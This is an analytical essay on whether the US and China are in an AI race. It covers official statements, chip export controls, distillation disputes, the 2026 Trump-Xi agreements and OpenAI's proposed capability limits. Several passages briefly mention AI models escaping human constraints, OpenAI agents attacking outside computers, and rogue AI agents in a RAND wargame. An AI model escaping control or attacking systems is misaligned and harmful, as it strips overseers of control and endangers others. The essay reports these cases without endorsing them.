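American opinion on AI looks different from British opinion on dreadnoughts, since most voters in these polls want safety rules as well as a lead in AI. A president who agreed to limits on AI might face less public opposition than talk of a race suggests. But the polls were not taken during a crisis. The British campaign for more dreadnoughts followed a government warning about Germany, and a similar warning about Chinese AI could change American opinion quickly.

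## What governments and companies say and do

A government that believed losing the AI race meant ruin would probably spend as countries do in a major war, refuse to sell useful technology to its rival, and put its AI laboratories under guard. American officials often talk as if they believed this, but they mostly act as if losing would be a serious setback. Chinese officials seldom talk that way, and most of their visible conduct is consistent with a long industrial competition.

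### American statements

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* recounts. The $5 billion Genesis Mission that followed is far smaller relative to the economy than the Manhattan Project was.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is called *Winning the Race*. Its opening lines, quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026), describe a race for "global dominance". The White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Despite the plan's title, these stakes are a matter of degree, since a country with the second-largest ecosystem would set fewer standards and earn less money but would not lose everything. The White House also compares AI to the space race,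 which the Soviet Union lost while keeping its independence and its missiles.

Other officials have used stronger language. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The Pentagon used the phrase "AI arms race" in its January 2026 strategy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to build AI into various systems, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Teams in mathematical models of AI races make the same trade when they give up safety for speed. But Hegseth was discussing military AI in general, and accepting an unreliable planning tool does not mean accepting a risk of human extinction.

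Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On September 24, 2026, before meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) also quotes him as saying that China agreed. But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the same summit.

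Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence", including AI that already exists. His talks with Xi about "super intelligence" are therefore not evidence that either man expects AI far beyond human ability.

Some of his advisers have rejected that expectation. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". That goal is about market share, which a country can gain to a greater or lesser degree.

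Public statements can understate what leaders fear as well as exaggerate it. The Biden administration talked less in public about binary stakes but may have believed in them more strongly. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, the beliefs spread among US policymakers that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Axios reporters who had spoken privately with Biden's senior officials wrote in January 2025 that the officials had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead.

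Wanting to stay ahead of China is also different from wanting to race to superintelligence. In early 2025, Katzke and Futerman described the dominant view in American politics as support for a general technological advantage, which does not require such a race. Most of the statements above fit that description.

### Chinese statements

In 2017, China's State Council announced the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Later plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an aging population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

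Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that is smarter than people. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. None of these gave one country permanent control over other countries, although early industrial powers used their lead to conquer much of the world.

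Views on AGI vary more among Chinese researchers and executives than across the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But some prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. People who believe this have less reason to fear a rival whose main advantage is a larger data center.

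Chinese diplomats reject the language of winning and losing. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that neither country should seek "unilateral absolute advantage" or treat the relationship as a zero-sum game. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) also reports his view that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI and not guard against each other. A country that is behind would say this whatever it believed, since it gains most if the leader stops guarding against it.

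In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning is harder to dismiss as diplomacy because the essay's main audience was Chinese. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

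The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders have never considered superintelligence. Officials who expect an intelligence explosion might decide to restrain it, or that they must reach it first. The essay treats it as a danger, which is some evidence for restraint. But the American leaders who talk most about the danger of losing control of AI also want to stay ahead, so fear of the technology does not rule out a race.

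### Who built the race narrative

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in 2025 that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He and three colleagues developed the argument in a further paper, which one of them summarized for Transformer in 2026. They trace this idea through advertisements, company submissions, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns, and ask which policies each speaker wanted. The summary also compares the idea with Chinese plans and spending.

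Some trace American fears of losing to China back to China's 2017 AI plan. Technology companies soon used these fears to argue against restrictions and to seek government funding. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

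Companies cite competition with China to argue for very different policies, and each company's proposals are close to its own commercial interest. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, and used the competition to argue for new data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Google also described a "global AI competition" in its submission. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

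This is good evidence that companies have promoted the story, but a claim they profit from can still be true. Zuckerberg, for example, was right that Chinese companies would become serious competitors. Whether China is racing depends on what China does, so knowing who repeats the warning and why cannot settle the question.

The strongest evidence against the view of Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues comes from China. The State Council wrote the 2017 plan without American help. Chinese companies' models have since come within a few months of the best American ones, and the companies' leaders say they want AGI. The government also treats AI as a matter of national security. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, and the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion)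 in investment. And a secret government project would leave little trace in public plans.

But most of this evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues do not deny. There is much less evidence that its government wants to reach superintelligence before the United States and use it to dominate the world. Chinese leaders have made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably need. Private investment has also been much lower than in the United States. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

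Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the organizations the article credits with shaping Biden's policy on AI and China. The magazine discloses this, and its account is somewhat more credible because it criticizes its funder's network.

Talk of an AI race can affect China even if it began as an exaggeration. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Arbel and Tokson warn that such talk could create a security dilemma.

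### Chip sales and copying

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, partly because it believed that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Of all the US government's actions on AI, these controls come closest to what one would expect from a government that saw the stakes as binary.

The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. It licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the best. But on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted access again. The new limits also cover data centers in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*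 (2026).

A government convinced that computing power would decide its survival would not sell its rival the second-best chips. The usual defense of selling them to China is that China will otherwise build its own, and that America benefits if Chinese AI runs on American hardware. This argument makes sense if the competition lasts decades, but little sense if it ends within two or three years, because China could not build equivalent chips in time and would benefit from having American ones.

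China's response supports the same conclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind. If leaders in Beijing thought the next two years would decide everything, they would presumably want every chip they could buy. Instead, they seem willing to accept weaker AI now to depend less on the United States later. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bessent has an interest in making American policy look successful and Chinese companies may have been getting chips in other ways. But it is consistent with what Chinese commentators told their readers in July, which was that tighter American controls would only speed up self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026).

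Some of those commentators also claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in the "global AI race". So Chinese media also describe AI as a race, at least when they think China is doing well.

The two countries also argue about distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

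Distillation shows that Chinese companies want to keep up, and that copying advances is cheaper than making them. It reveals little about what the Chinese government thinks it would lose by coming second. Arbel and Tokson argue that when the leader speeds up, its rivals can speed up too, which is a more awkward point for supporters of racing. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

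The American response to distillation has also been limited. Officials have issued warnings and restricted chips, and companies have closed accounts, but nobody has publicly threatened to sabotage a Chinese laboratory.

### Whether it is an arms race

The phrase "AI arms race" was already common when Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, tested it against the definition Wallace used in 1979. Under that definition, the rivals must be roughly comparable in strength, shape their defense policies around each other, and increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.

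Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions of comparable strength and linked policies, but they did not meet the one on spending. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. In the 2020 fiscal year, the Pentagon spent an estimated $5 billion on AI research and development, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons.

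Newer figures on AI spending do not reverse this verdict, because Wallace's threshold applies to the whole military budget. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer, or about 31 percent a year. But to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 4.5 to 10 percent, the Pentagon would have to spend almost $40 billion more on AI in a single year. Scharre later estimated that AI made up 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling that share in a year would add only one percentage point to the budget's growth.

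These figures depend heavily on what people count as AI. The Pentagon's request for 2021 was less than a sixth of the outside estimate for 2020, probably because the two measured different things. Officials can also relabel an old program as AI, which makes AI spending appear to grow when nothing else has changed.

The requests also fell short of what advocates of competition wanted. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. Three years later, the request had a little more than doubled.

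Total military spending comes closer to Wallace's threshold. The Trump administration asked for a 13 percent increase in defense spending for 2026, or roughly 10 percent after inflation. China's official military budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025. But one year of rapid growth in American spending is not a mutual buildup, and the American increase includes a lot of money for ships, munitions and missile defense.

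Scharre's verdict therefore still holds for AI, as far as published figures show, although the case is less clear than it was in 2021. The biggest gap in those figures is China's spending on military AI, which it does not publish, so nobody can demonstrate the matching growth that an arms race requires. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. But his company sold AI to the Pentagon and had won a $249 million deal there in 2022, so his estimate needs independent support.

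A test based on military spending, such as Wallace's index, could miss an arms race in AI because companies pay for most of the development. A better test would compare each year what each country's forces can do with AI, but neither government publishes enough information for this.

#### Dangers without an arms race

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race" does, but he still sees risks in military AI and worries most about speed. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, once asked what the United States should do if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people can, "even if they're bad". Pressure to match that speed could lead to what Brundage calls a flash war.

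Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, and regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices move too fast. No regulator can halt a war between the United States and China, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to pause one.

Fear of falling behind may also lead armies to skip tests. Schedule pressure can have the same effect even without a foreign race. Under such pressure, developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. An AI system can be harder to test than an aircraft because it may fail in ways its designers did not think to look for.

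Armed forces are also used to accidents, which accounted for nearly a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020. Officers who accept such losses as normal may accept unreliable AI too. The harm could be greater, because an AI system that wrongly reports an attack could start a war, while an aircraft crash usually kills only the people on board.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. The September agreements are the firmest. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and a White House fact sheet both confirm a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

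The US and China use different names for their dialogue. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This difference leaves unclear whether the talks are about today's AI, future AI or both.

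The results of the Shenzhen meeting are less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails without explaining what they were. Bessent said on television the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but did not mention guardrails or military decisions.

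| Reported result | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | In writing | In writing |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | In writing | In writing |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September) | In writing | Official text uses "AI" |
| Work on military crisis communication (September) | Confirmed | In writing |
| Exchange of methods for testing models (November) | Expected by Bessent | Absent from the official account |
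| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Press report | Absent from the official account |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's account | General call for human control |

Bessent also described the military understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no major military operation should begin without a human. The second, narrower version would allow a drone to choose and attack a target by itself during an operation that a general had approved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Part of it has a firmer precedent, because President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

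The incident channel is also vague. Neither government has defined an incident or announced what each must tell the other, so it is unclear whether an event like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computers would count. This matters because a country may be most reluctant to report the accidents that reveal how far its AI has advanced. The channel could still help. In RAND's wargame about rogue AI agents, players had to decide whether China was behind a cyberattack, and a quick message from Beijing might have helped them decide if they believed it.

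The US and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, a less noticed promise that may be just as useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Those groups could help in a crisis whether or not AI caused it.

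Both governments have kept these commitments limited. None of the agreements restricts how powerful a model either country may build or provides for inspections. Bessent described plans to compare ways of testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he insisted that the countries would keep competing. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

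These talks are only weak evidence that leaders don't see the stakes as binary. A leader who thinks the race will decide everything still has a reason to avoid an accidental war in the meantime. Chip sales are better evidence, because they help the rival compete.

Disputes over technology also continued throughout the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disagreements over chips and export controls unresolved. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". This is also the arrangement's weakness, since much of it rests on the two leaders' personal relationship and could end if that relationship does.

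### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed more restraint than either government had. They suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

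This is a sharp change in tone from 2025, when OpenAI urged the government to make sure that American AI prevailed over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". That August, Brockman helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might give China the lead. The change may be sincere, since AI progressed much faster in 2026 and OpenAI's agents had caused a serious incident. A limit could also benefit a leading company by making it harder for others to overtake it.

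The proposal needs a way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. If companies that trust each other fairly well cannot agree on a measure, rival governments will find it even harder to agree on one.

China is the larger difficulty. If only American laboratories followed the limits, Chinese ones could catch up within months, and American companies would soon face pressure to drop them. If Chinese laboratories joined, someone would have to check that both countries' laboratories were complying. The dialogue that Trump and Xi set up is an obvious place to discuss how, but the Trump administration's opposition to global governance may rule out the inspectors such an agreement would need.
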